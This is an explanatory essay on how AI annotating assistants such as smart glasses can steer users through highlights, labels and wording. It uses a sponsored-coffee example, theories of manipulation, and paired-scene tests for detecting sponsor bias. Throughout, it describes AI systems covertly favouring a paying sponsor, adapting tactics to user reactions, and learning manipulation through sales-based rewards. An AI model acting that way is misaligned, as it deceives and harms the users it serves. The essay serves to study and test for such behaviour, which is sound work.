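# Influence through live annotation of what a person sees and hears, and how to test for it

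## What an annotating assistant does and where it can influence the user

An annotating assistant is an AI system that adds highlights, labels, captions or summaries to what a person is seeing or hearing. It may run on smart glasses, earbuds or a phone, usually with help from a company's servers. A highlight is a cue, such as a coloured outline or a chime, that makes one thing stand out without describing it. A label attaches words, a score or a symbol to a particular thing or person. A summary stands in for something longer that the person saw, heard or could have read. The user is the person who wears or carries the assistant, and the operator is the company or other party that decides how the assistant selects and words annotations.

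The idea predates today's AI. The *Augmented Reality Primer* from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab gave the examples of showing ratings for restaurants along a street and attaching names to faces. Multimodal models, which take in live video and sound as well as text, have since made it possible to interpret almost any scene, and sales of smart glasses have grown quickly. According to market research cited in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), shipments of glasses without displays rose 210% in 2024, and were 139% higher in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier.

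A street or a shop contains far more than anyone wants to hear about, so an assistant is useful largely because of what it leaves out. Choosing what to mention can also steer the user. Suppose a user is looking at a shelf of five similar coffees, and the maker of one has paid the assistant's operator to promote it. A user choosing at random would pick the sponsored coffee 20% of the time. The assistant could raise that share without saying anything false or recommending a purchase, and it could do so at several stages of its work.

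### From the camera to the annotation

The chain has five steps: sensing, recognising, selecting, wording, and displaying or speaking.

The glasses first have to capture the shelf. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial models carry a camera of 12 to 16 megapixels, along with microphones and motion sensors. Their batteries hold less than a twentieth of the charge of a typical phone's, so constant watching would drain them quickly. In some models, a small low-power chip waits for a wake word or a movement while the main processor sleeps. The designers therefore choose which events wake the system, and whatever the sensors miss cannot appear in an annotation. More detail can be lost before the data reaches the server, where the large models run. One system that Yuan and colleagues describe estimates the user's task and uses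 that estimate to decide which visual content to send. If the estimate is "comparing prices", the system may leave out the small print about where the beans come from. Some omissions therefore result from battery or network limits and have nothing to do with a sponsor, but they may affect the user in the same way.

Next the software identifies what is in the image, in this case five packets of coffee with their brands and prices. This step can favour one party before any deliberate selection begins. An operator might train its system on images of the sponsor's packaging from every angle, but on only one catalogue photograph of each of the other four coffees. The assistant would then provide plenty of information about the sponsor's coffee and hardly any about the rest. Stored information about the user also affects how the software interprets a scene, so the same shelf may produce different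 results for someone whose history includes a lot of decaffeinated coffee.

Most omission happens when the assistant selects what to mention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the five coffees on a shelf has eight facts worth knowing, including its price, weight, roast, origin and average review. An assistant that mentions two of these 40 facts has 780 possible pairs to choose from, all of them true. It has little room to steer a user who asks which coffee is cheapest, but a user who asks "Which should I get?" leaves nearly the whole choice to the assistant. Some systems also offer information unasked. AiGet, a research prototype that Yuan and colleagues cover, does this using the wearer's gaze, surroundings and profile. Such a system chooses when to speak as well as what to say, and a remark about the sponsored coffee could influence the user more if it came just as they reached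 for a different one.

Fourth, the assistant chooses the wording. Suppose the sponsored coffee costs $9 and the others cost $7.50, $10, $11 and $12. The assistant could truthfully describe the sponsored coffee as "second cheapest of the five" or "20% more expensive than the cheapest".

Finally, the assistant delivers the annotation to the user. Speech is sequential, so it has to mention one of the coffees first. A display can show several at once but has little room, and the operator chooses the text's size, colour and position and how long it stays up. The display can also draw an outline around one packet without using any words.

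Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, compress the process into a formula, which in simplified notation reads:

(y, s′, α) = F(o, s, q; B)

Here o is the recent stream of sight, sound and motion, s is what the system has stored about the user and the situation, and q is what the user wants, whether stated or inferred. B is the budget of power, heat, weight, network and display space. The program F turns these into feedback y, an updated memory s′ and sometimes an action α, such as setting a reminder. Two users at the same shelf can receive different annotations because their s and q differ. A sponsor's payment has no symbol and would work through F, which the operator controls and the user cannot inspect. Zhang and colleagues propose that designers maximise the output's usefulness subject to caps on delay, energy use, heat, privacy risk and social disruption. None of these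 caps limits how far the output shifts what the user believes or buys.

### What people can buy in late 2026

Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses, which start at $799, have a small colour display in the right lens. Meta says they can caption conversations live, translate speech, signs and menus, recommend nearby places, give walking directions and answer questions about what the wearer sees. A cheaper pair, from $299, has no display. On Meta's Ray-Ban models without a display, translations play through open-ear speakers and a transcript appears in the phone app, according to Slator's *Meta Glasses Language AI Features*.

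Google and Samsung opened pre-orders in November 2026 for glasses that run Google's assistant, Gemini. The glasses start at $395 and ship on 10 December in the United States and South Korea (Gizchina, *Samsung Gemini Glasses Ship Dec 10 From $395*, 2026). These first models give spoken responses and have no display. In its announcement, *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* (Izadi, 2026), Google promised reviews of the restaurant the wearer is walking past, summaries of missed messages, and translation in a voice that matches the speaker's tone and pitch. Samsung adds personalised suggestions, such as a coffee shop on the wearer's walking route. Earbuds can also give spoken help without a camera of their own. Apple's AirPods, paired with an iPhone, have offered live translation since 2025.

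Yuan and colleagues tabulate twelve products released between September 2023 and June 2026. All twelve have speakers, but six have no display. At the coffee shelf, a user of one of those six would hear a spoken sentence, and the operator would choose which coffees it named, in what order and in what terms. A glowing outline that stays fixed to one packet as the user's head moves needs more capable hardware, because the glasses must track where the packet is.

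All these lists record what companies advertise. Zhang and colleagues distinguish advertised features from independently demonstrated behaviour, and anyone judging an assistant has to do the same. For example, a product page can show that glasses recommend restaurants, but it doesn't explain how the glasses rank them.

Research prototypes go further, mainly by acting unasked and connecting what their cameras capture to other services. Besides AiGet, Yuan and colleagues describe VisionClaw, which links live first-person video to software agents that can shop, take notes and control devices, and Satori, which generates step-by-step guidance from the user's actions and apparent goal. Companies are working in the same direction. In June 2026, *Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses could soon recognise who you're looking at* (Cross, 2026) reported that naming the person in view was a possible future feature,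 and TechRadar's *Meta's super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works* described always-watching glasses as still in development.

However, the distinction between answering and volunteering is already unclear. Samsung's coffee-shop suggestion is personalised, so stored information about the user helps to pick the shop. Meta promises that information will appear on its display "only when needed". The user decides part of what counts as needed through the settings, and the operator decides the rest.

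### Annotating a view and altering a sense of reality

Louis Rosenberg is an engineer who worked on augmented reality at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in the early 1990s. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) distinguishes devices that annotate a person's view from devices that change the person's mental model of what is there. Today's smart glasses annotate the view. Headsets such as the Apple Vision Pro and Meta Quest 3 can change the mental model, which Rosenberg calls true augmented reality.

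The difference depends on distal attribution, the process by which the brain assigns a sensation to something out in the world. When a hiker's stick sinks into mud, the nerves that fire are in the hand and arm, but the hiker perceives soft ground at the far end of the stick and adjusts the next step. A film projected on a wall doesn't have this effect, because nobody concludes that the room continues into the wall. To pass as real, a virtual object must stay in its place in three dimensions, respond naturally to the user and interact believably with real objects, and what the user sees, hears and feels must stay synchronized. In the Air Force work, a delay of 70 milliseconds between the senses could be enough to break the effect. Consistency matters much more than picture quality. Furniture in a dim room seems real even though it is hard to see, but it would stop seeming real if someone's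 leg passed through it.

Rosenberg considers altered reality the more dangerous of the two because the user can mistake paid content for part of the world, and so has no reason to discount it. In one of the chapter's scenarios, a man shopping for a car overhears a couple at the next café table praising theirs. The couple is simulated, a sponsor has paid for the conversation, and the software changes the subject in response to the man's expression and pupils. Other scenarios hide real things, such as a homeless encampment behind a simulated construction fence. Altered reality can differ only slightly from ordinary annotation. On the coffee shelf, a bright outline and a simulated spotlight both highlight the sponsored packet, but the user can tell that the glasses drew the outline and mistakes the spotlight for the shop's own lighting.

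The reasoning is plausible, but the chapter reports no experiment that compares the influence of the two. Its laboratory findings concern whether people accept virtual objects as real, not whether they buy what the objects advertise. Users may also take added sound for real sooner than added images. When a translation imitates the speaker's tone and pitch, a user could easily mistake the software's choice of words for the speaker's own.

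An annotation can still do harm when the user knows it is artificial. An earlier essay by Rosenberg, quoted in Zona-M's *The real dangers of Augmented Reality are the LEGITIMATE ones* (2022), imagines third parties paying to float words such as "Alcoholic", "Immigrant" or "Democrat" over the heads of passers-by. Wearers would know the words weren't physically there, but they would still read them and could seldom check them before deciding whether to stop and talk. Rosenberg also expects people to defer to a voice in the ear that they believe is cleverer than they are, much as they defer to human experts, and this deference depends on their knowing that the voice is an AI.

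The café scenario includes another mechanism, which doesn't depend on illusion. The system tries to influence the user, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Rosenberg compares this loop to a thermostat and wants regulators to ban it. Ordinary labels would be enough for the loop to work, since the camera that identifies the coffees can also record which one the user picked up after each kind of label. Knowing that every visible label comes from a computer also doesn't help the user learn about labels that did not appear.

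### Describing and measuring influence at the shelf

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, which affects what people choose even when the options stay the same. The shop's shelf heights and price tags are already one choice architecture for the coffees, and the assistant adds a second. It cannot avoid doing so, because any spoken list has to put some brand first, even if the order is alphabetical.

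Salience is how strongly something stands out from its surroundings and draws the eye or ear. A red coffee packet among four brown ones is salient even without an assistant. An assistant that outlines the packet its operator prefers makes that packet salient without adding any information about the coffee inside.

To find out whether an annotation changed anything, a tester needs a baseline to compare the annotated experience with. The 20% from random choice is a poor baseline because shoppers do not choose at random, and the sponsored coffee may be a famous brand that sells well anyway. Comparing people who own the glasses with people who do not is little better, since owners may be richer or fonder of coffee. The tester can instead run a randomised comparison, assigning users at random to see the annotation or not. With enough users, the two groups then differ only in the annotation and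 in small chance imbalances.

If 24% of 400 users who see no annotation choose the sponsored coffee, and 31% of 400 users who see it outlined do, the estimated effect is 7 percentage points. Random assignment gives that estimate a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the data are consistent with a true effect of roughly 1 to 13 points. Comparing the 31% with the 20% expected from random choice would put the effect at 11 points, but 4 of those points come from the coffee's ordinary popularity. A baseline in which the assistant outlines one of the five coffees at random would instead measure how much the sponsor gains by controlling where the outline goes. Whether any such gain amounts to manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined.

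Percentage points suit a yes-or-no outcome. For ratings and beliefs, researchers often use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Suppose users rate the sponsored coffee from 0 to 100, with an average of 60 and an SD of 20. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie between 40 and 80. A label that raises the average to 64 has an effect of 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 SD. Researchers can compare this with results from studies that use other scales. For example, a rise of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 is also 0.2 SD. With an effect of that size, the average user who sees the label rates the coffee higher than about 58% of users who don't. The label may still not increase sales, because a user can rate the sponsored coffee more highly and still prefer another one.

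## Deciding which influences count as manipulation

If an outline raises the sponsored coffee's share of choices from 24% to 31%, it has influenced some users. But an honest price comparison could have had an equally large effect, so we can't tell from the size of the effect alone whether the outline manipulated anyone.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with two other kinds of influence. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh, and coercion leaves the person no acceptable alternative. Glasses that read out all five prices would be persuading the wearer, while glasses that blocked payment for every coffee except the sponsor's would come close to coercion. Most of what an annotating assistant can do falls between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, records wide disagreement about what makes influence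 of this in-between kind manipulative. Some philosophers treat manipulation as bypassing reason, some as trickery and some as pressure, such as nagging or guilt trips. Pressure is the least relevant of these when someone is choosing from a shelf, though an assistant that kept asking "Are you sure?" would be applying it.

The four accounts of manipulation below come from writing about people, advertising and online platforms. Nobody tested them on live annotation, so applying them to the following example rests on argument. A user choosing between five packets of coffee in a shop asks, "Which should I get?" The user's glasses outline a $9 packet and add the words "second cheapest of the five", which is true. A sponsor has paid for the outline, the operator has no reason to think this coffee suits the user best, and nothing at the shelf discloses the payment.

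### Four accounts at the coffee shelf

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it, or if it undermines assumptions that people can usually rely on. The user at the shelf can see the outline, but someone who has asked for a recommendation will normally assume that the outline answers the question, and the undisclosed payment makes that assumption false.

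Hidden influence typically works by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, such as their tendency to be drawn to whatever stands out, and it works better when it targets one person's particular weaknesses. An assistant that showed sponsored outlines only on evenings when the user was tired would be more worrying than one that showed them to everybody. But Susser and colleagues regard exploitation and targeting as means, and require only that someone hid the influence on purpose. If the sponsor went unmentioned only because a low battery cut the glasses' message short, that would not be manipulation.

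The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that smokers can tell roughly who put the pictures there and why. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. By the same reasoning, someone wearing the glasses doesn't need to be told why bright outlines attract the eye, but does need to be told that a sponsor bought this one.

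Under this account, a "paid placement" label that the user reads and understands removes the manipulation, because the user can then weigh the outline like any other sales pitch. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, considers this too lenient. In one example, a marketing expert nearing thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how they reached her, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk adds that if manipulation requires hidden influence, a user who spots the trick was never manipulated, so whether the operator counts as manipulative depends on how alert the user was.

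Susser and colleagues would say that open influence is either irresistible, and so coercive, or resistible, in which case the person has simply acted on bad reasons. They partly address the problem of the alert user by also defining manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A tester needs this definition because an operator that sells hidden outlines shouldn't pass just because some users recognized the attempt to influence them.

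In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) sets out ideals for three "psychological levers". Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are true and relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should match what the person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and make things stand out in proportion to their importance. For Noggle, a person acts manipulatively when they try to move someone away from these ideals. This account suits highlights well, since a highlight can draw attention to the wrong thing without stating anything false. Noggle also counts deliberate omissions as manipulative, as when a charity fails to mention how much of each donation goes on salaries. The coffee outline is manipulative if the operator believes that something else, such as the packets' weights, matters more to this user than the packet that the outline makes conspicuous.

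Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own ideals. An operator that sincerely but wrongly thinks the sponsored coffee is best for the user gives bad advice but doesn't manipulate, just as a person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. Noggle concedes that this makes manipulation hard to prove, because an outsider must find out what the influencer considered appropriate and what effect the influencer expected. A company can be easier to examine than a friend, since its ranking rules and design documents may record what staff thought relevant. But this standard also gives an operator a reason not to check whether its recommendations are good for the user. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers use ideals that don't depend on what the influencer believes. That removes the reason to avoid checking, but someone then has to decide what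 is truly relevant to a person buying coffee.

The two accounts also conflict over well-meant steering. In an example from Susser and colleagues, friends secretly arrange for someone to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and the person decides not to drink that evening and agrees that this was the better decision. Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation because the plan was hidden, whereas under Noggle's account it would be a kind of counselling. Glasses that quietly outlined the decaffeinated coffee for a bad sleeper would raise the same dispute.

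Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. An influencer manipulates by trying to get someone to do, think or feel something through some method, while disregarding whether that method reveals to the person any reasons for doing so. The influencer need not want to mislead anyone, so the definition can cover software that learns by trial and error. Suppose the operator tries 40 combinations of colour, wording and timing on users and keeps whichever sells the most sponsored coffee. The operator would keep the winning combination whether or not it gave them useful information about the coffee. A tester can check for this disregard by raising the sponsored coffee's price to $15 and seeing whether the software still outlines it.

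Klenk's account is broad enough that a cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level manipulates customers if the manager cares about their health but not about showing them the reasons to eat fruit. Klenk accepts this because manipulation in this sense isn't always wrong. A tester who finds careless influence therefore still has to judge whether it is acceptable.

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) defines an influence as manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) instead refers to influence that fails to respect this capacity, and says this definition covers many cases but not all. One example is a property company that draws tenants' attention to the monthly rent and away from high charges for electricity, water and repairs. An assistant that quoted the price of each coffee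 but never its weight would be doing something similar.

"Sufficiently" is hard to define. A "turn left" arrow engages almost no reflection, and nobody minds. Susser and colleagues point out that any threshold is a value judgement, and Barnhill (2016) questions whether a lack of deliberation should define manipulation at all. Baron (2016) proposes an amendment that is easier to measure, in which manipulation is designed to prevent good reflection or the choice it would have produced. Good reflection is open-minded and serves the decision-maker's own goals. For a $9 purchase, it might mean spending ten seconds comparing prices and weights.

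The table applies the four accounts to variations on the shelf. These verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| What happens | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator hides the payment and doubts that the coffee suits the user | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Probably manipulation |
| The same outline carries a clear "paid placement" label | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Depends on whether the user still compares |
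| The glasses outline decaf for a bad sleeper and conceal the reason | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if the operator doesn't care about revealing the reason | Probably manipulation |
| Software keeps the outline that sells most, and nobody meant to mislead or conceal | Doubtful | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Probably manipulation |

The last row is the most important for an AI system. Two of the accounts depend on somebody's intention, but a learning system can come to influence people in ways that nobody intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses to this problem, including dropping the requirement of intent and holding designers responsible for not taking enough care. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other. If that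 is right, a builder should not rely on the defence that nobody intended to manipulate.

### Observing incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers who have given up on finding a single definition of manipulation sometimes ask which feature of an influence prompts the complaint, and whether that feature is objectionable. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provides four such features suited to machines: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses on systems that learn to manipulate without their designers intending it, and applies the four features to recommender systems and language models.

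A system has an incentive to influence the user if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can map this with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to connect the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. An assistant that earns a commission would have this path:

outline → user's choice → commission

The system has an incentive to control the user's choice because its decision affects its reward through that choice. If human raters instead scored each outline against the user's request, the reward would not depend on the purchase, but the system would have an incentive to impress the raters. An auditor needs access to the reward, the contracts and the training data to observe incentives. A model trained on advertising copy may imitate manipulative wording even if its reward has nothing to do with sales. Engineers can also create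 the incentive from outside by repeatedly keeping whichever version earns the most. An incentive does not prove that the system acts on it.

Intent concerns whether a system does so reliably. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent when an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, without assuming that the machine has a mind. There is no agreed measure of intent, and several proposals require reading the system's internal model of the world, which is often impossible. A more practical method is to change what the system's actions achieve and see whether its behaviour adapts. At the shelf, a tester could simulate a user who ignores outlines but responds to spoken price comparisons. If the assistant switched to speech and kept favouring the sponsor, that would look like planning. If it tried actions at random and favoured the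 sponsor once in a thousand runs, an accident would be more likely.

Covertness is the degree to which users are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Asking users directly whether the system influenced them is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest using people's understanding of the system as a proxy. A tester could show users new shelves and ask which packet the assistant will outline. If 80% predict the cheapest packet and the assistant outlines the sponsor's, most users have misunderstood what it does. Users could also misunderstand an honest system, so a wrong prediction is only partial evidence of covertness.

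Carroll and colleagues discuss defining an action as harmful to someone if that person would have been better off on balance without it. At the shelf, the harm might be a few dollars lost or a less enjoyable cup. Carroll and colleagues caution against treating every change from the user's starting point as harm, because people change anyway and often for the better. Harm is a poor test of whether manipulation occurred, since well-meant manipulation can leave its target better off, but it is more useful for deciding how much a case matters.

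Current experiments tend to combine a hidden aim with a measured effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and measures changes in belief to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation protects people. It builds on earlier work in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. Testers could measure belief change after an annotation in the same way, but the effects may differ in size because an AI has many more opportunities to influence someone in a conversation than with a two-word label. The choice of comparison also matters, because accurate labels change beliefs too.

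### If no annotation is neutral

An operator might object that assistants can't possibly meet this standard, since any order or selection favours some brand. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented, meant to improve people's decisions, have similarly argued that since people must frame a choice somehow, deliberately picking one frame isn't manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an example. Jones is on a crowded subway car, heading to a job interview, and notices a rival for the same job standing by the door. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, and Jones uses this as cover to push the rival onto the platform just as the doors close. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the push. Similarly, the fact that the glasses must mention some coffee first doesn't justify selling the first mention.

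Susser and colleagues similarly argue that no one is free of all influence, so autonomy cannot require its absence. A tester can still compare the assistant's influence with that of a specified alternative. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers face the same problem with recommender systems, where the alternative might be random recommendations, a competitor's system or no platform at all. For an annotating assistant, four baselines are useful: no annotation, random annotation, annotation by the user's stated criteria, and what the user would endorse if fully informed.

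They can lead to different verdicts on the same outline. In an example with invented numbers, users tell their glasses to point out the cheapest coffee. The packet with the lowest price costs $7.50 for 200 grams, or $3.75 per 100 grams. The other four packets hold 250 grams each, and one of them, a sponsored coffee, costs $9, or $3.60 per 100 grams. The glasses outline the sponsored coffee because it is sponsored, and 31% of users choose it.

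| Baseline | Share choosing the sponsored coffee | Effect of the sponsored outline |
|---|---|---|
| No annotation | 24% | 7 points towards the sponsor |
| Outline on a random packet | 22% | 9 points towards the sponsor |
| Outline on the packet with the lowest price, as requested | 10% | 21 points towards the sponsor |
| Full information, including the payment, and time to reflect | 45% | 14 points away from the sponsor |

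Comparison with no annotation is a poor test of acceptability, because an assistant that warned users about an allergen would have a large effect and deserve credit for it. The second figure is slightly below the first because a random outline lands on a rival's packet four times out of five and draws some buyers there. Comparison with what users asked for shows that the outline steered many of them wrong. The last comparison gives the opposite result, because well-informed users would have chosen the sponsored coffee more often. Most of those who asked for the cheapest turned out to care about the price by weight.

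In that last row, the outline helped users only by luck, because payment determined where it went. If a rival cut the price of its 250-gram packet to $8, or $3.20 per 100 grams, the informed choice would change but the outline would stay where it was. The operator could still cite the row as proof that the outline helped users, but Klenk's account explains why the luck doesn't excuse the operator.

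When a user has made a request, their stated criteria are the best main standard, because the user can check the result against them and the operator cannot easily redefine them. Informed endorsement works better as a check on that standard. It reveals what users didn't know to ask, but somebody has to decide which facts count as full information, and an operator could claim to know what users "really" want. In this example, the glasses could satisfy both by showing that the $7.50 packet has the lowest price and the $9 packet costs less by weight. Where the two conflict, the assistant should tell the user why and let the user choose.

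### Whose aim the annotation serves

Two assistants could use identical outlines to change which coffee 7 in every 100 users choose. One might move them to the coffee with the lowest price by weight, as they asked, while the other moves them to the sponsor's coffee.

The users of the first assistant chose the direction in which it influences them. Carroll and colleagues observe that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. Because the users made the request, they also know that the outline marks a low price by weight, so they can ignore it when they would rather have a better coffee and notice when it is wrong. They cannot learn anything about the coffee from the sponsor's outline, which looks the same.

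Sunstein (2022) also points out in *Manipulation As Theft* that manipulation replaces a person's choice with that of outsiders who lack critical information. The user knows how much money is left this week and who is coming for breakfast, and the sponsor knows neither. A shift towards the user's request draws on knowledge that a shift towards the sponsor's aim ignores. The two aims can still coincide, as they did in the example of price by weight.

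However, consent can be too general to rule out manipulation. O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting People, Places & Media*, describe the benefits of glasses that highlight healthier food or warn of allergens, but they also foresee headsets sold more cheaply because they carry advertising, and use the phrase "consent to manipulate". A buyer who accepts advertisements in return for a discount has agreed to see some paid outlines, but may not know, at the shelf months later, which outlines are paid. Stated criteria can also mislead if the operator chooses the options and offers only "popular" and "recommended".

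An influence can be manipulative even if it serves the user's aim. If a user asked for help spending less and the glasses showed a false warning that their bank account was overdrawn, this would still be manipulation on Noggle's view, because the operator would be causing a belief it knew to be false.

### Questions that a test can answer

Laws and developers' rules define manipulation in their own ways, and philosophers will continue to disagree about it, but a tester can still look for the features that each account treats as important. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* criticises "laundry list" theories, which call an influence manipulative if it has some or all of a list of features, because they give designers little clear guidance. Testers should therefore keep the answers to the questions below separate instead of combining them into one score.

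- Does the system or its operator gain more when the user picks the sponsored product? (Carroll and colleagues, incentives)
- When one way of favouring the sponsor stops working, does the assistant switch to another? (Carroll and colleagues, intent)
- Can users predict what the assistant will mark, and do they know who paid for it? (Susser and colleagues; Carroll and colleagues, covertness)
- Does the assistant favour the sponsor more when the user is tired, hurried or upset? (Susser and colleagues, exploitation and targeting)
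- Do the operator's own records rate an omitted fact as more relevant to the request than the one the assistant mentioned? (Noggle)
- Does the assistant keep marking a product after the reasons to choose it have gone? (Klenk)
- Do users compare fewer relevant facts with the annotation than without it? (Sunstein)
- Do users choose differently from people who had full information and time to reflect? (Baron)
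- Are users worse off than they would have been without the annotation? (Carroll and colleagues, harm)

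## Testing the assistant on paired scenes before anyone uses it

A tester can answer several of these questions without any users by running paired-scene tests. To find out whether an assistant highlights a coffee because its maker pays, the tester can show it the same shelf twice, once with the maker as a sponsor and once without, and compare the outputs. Only the sponsorship differs between the two runs, so it must be the cause of any consistent difference in output.

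### Building and running the pairs

The tester first collects scenes like those users will encounter. For the coffee shelf, that means video from the glasses' camera, with glare and half-hidden packets, and the user's request. Existing benchmarks may supply other scenes. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) tests assistants on first-person video of everyday situations, such as a tap left running while someone cooks. It scores the timing and meaning of what the assistant volunteers, so a tester would have to add the sponsors and a measure of whose interest the output serves.

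Next, the tester changes one fact. A sponsorship deal usually reaches the assistant through the operator's hidden instructions or a product database, so the tester can change it there without editing the image. Changing a brand does require editing the image. The image pairs in *CounterCount* (2026) differ only in one small region, for example in how many tails a cat has, and people checked every pair. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes a person's apparent race or gender by editing only the face in a real photograph, so clothes and surroundings cannot explain a difference in the model's answers.

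Political pairs are harder to score because good answers to the two requests will differ. Anthropic compares a model's answers to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the score therefore takes into account how well the model engages with opposing views and how often it refuses, and that Anthropic acknowledges there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias. A simpler test for glasses would change only the party named on a campaign poster and check whether the assistant adds a fact-checking label to only one version.

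A tester can easily change two facts by accident. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI shopping agents choose products from screenshots of a mock shop with randomised positions, prices and tags. A "Sponsored" tag made the agents less likely to choose a product. But in *CAVEAT* (2026), moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised purchases by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 0 of 60 to 48 of 60. The two studies used different models and shops, but *CAVEAT* also changed the product's position along with its tag. Its sponsored slots are near the top of the results, and all three models in Allouah and colleagues' main experiment preferred the top row. To test the effect of the tag alone, a tester has to keep the position fixed.

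The assistant must also be able to perceive the change. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a test that asked five models whether the animal in an altered picture, such as a puma with five legs, had four legs. The models were always right about the original images but only 25% right about the altered ones. A model with strong expectations about a famous coffee might similarly overlook a new price, and its two outputs would match for the wrong reason. The tester can check by asking, in a separate session, what each packet is and what it costs. Asking the model to compare the two pictures is less reliable, since *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that models given both images don't always identify the relevant difference.

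The tester then runs each version in a fresh session with the same software, user profile and stored memory, and records what the assistant highlights, how it words any label or summary, and which facts it omits. To count omissions, the tester needs a list of facts drawn up beforehand, in this case the price, weight, roast, origin and average review of each coffee. The tester should also record any questions the assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how a shopping agent's choice of questions can serve a seller. For example, asking "Do you like dark roasts?" is useful to a sponsor that sells the only dark roast.

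People who don't know which version is which can score the outputs, or another AI model can do so if people check a sample, because the model can fail. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result, but in one attempt the scoring model used up its word allowance on hidden reasoning and returned blanks. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%.

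### An illustration with 400 pairs

Suppose a tester runs 400 pairs of shelf scenes. The maker of a particular coffee is a sponsor in only one scene of each pair.

| | Highlighted when unsponsored | Not highlighted when unsponsored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted when sponsored | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Not highlighted when sponsored | 22 | 218 | 240 |
| Total | 112 | 288 | 400 |

The assistant highlighted the coffee in 40% of the sponsored versions and 28% of the unsponsored ones, a difference of 12 percentage points. In 308 pairs the sponsorship made no difference. If it had no systematic effect, the other 92 pairs should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses, with about 46 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

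(70 − 22)² / (70 + 22) = 48² / 92 ≈ 25

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests, and a value of 25 in less than one in a million tests. The 95% margin of error on the 12-point difference is about plus or minus 4.6 points. With two unrelated sets of 400 scenes and the same percentages, the margin would be about 6.5 points, because differences between shelves would add noise.

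This is strong evidence that sponsorship caused this version of the assistant to highlight the coffee more often in scenes like these. The 22 pairs that went the other way don't contradict this conclusion, because a model can give different answers to identical input. The tester can measure that variation by running some pairs of identical scenes.

The 12 points refer to highlights, which users may not notice, so the result doesn't show that users would buy more of the coffee. It also doesn't show that anyone at the company intended the bias. To find out whether the sponsored coffee was a bad choice, the tester has to compare each highlight with the user's request. If users had asked for the cheapest coffee in 50 of the 70 pairs, and the sponsored coffee was not the cheapest in any of those 50, the assistant put the sponsor ahead of the request 50 times.

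The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten photographs each of 40 shelves would give much less evidence than photographs of 400 different shelves. The test could also miss a smaller bias. If the 92 pairs had split 55 to 37, a difference of 4.5 points, the statistic would have been only 3.5.

### Bias that nobody asked for

The assistant may favour this coffee even if nobody told it to. Models also acquire preferences in other ways, beginning with their training data, in which some brands appear far more often than others. Allouah and colleagues asked their agents only to choose something that would suit a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time from the same selection. Some brands of stapler never sold. The experiment can't separate the effect of the training data from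 that of later tuning, but the difference between the models must come from the models themselves. Switching the sponsor on and off would miss such a preference, because it would be present in both versions. To detect it, the tester would have to swap the brand names on otherwise identical packets.

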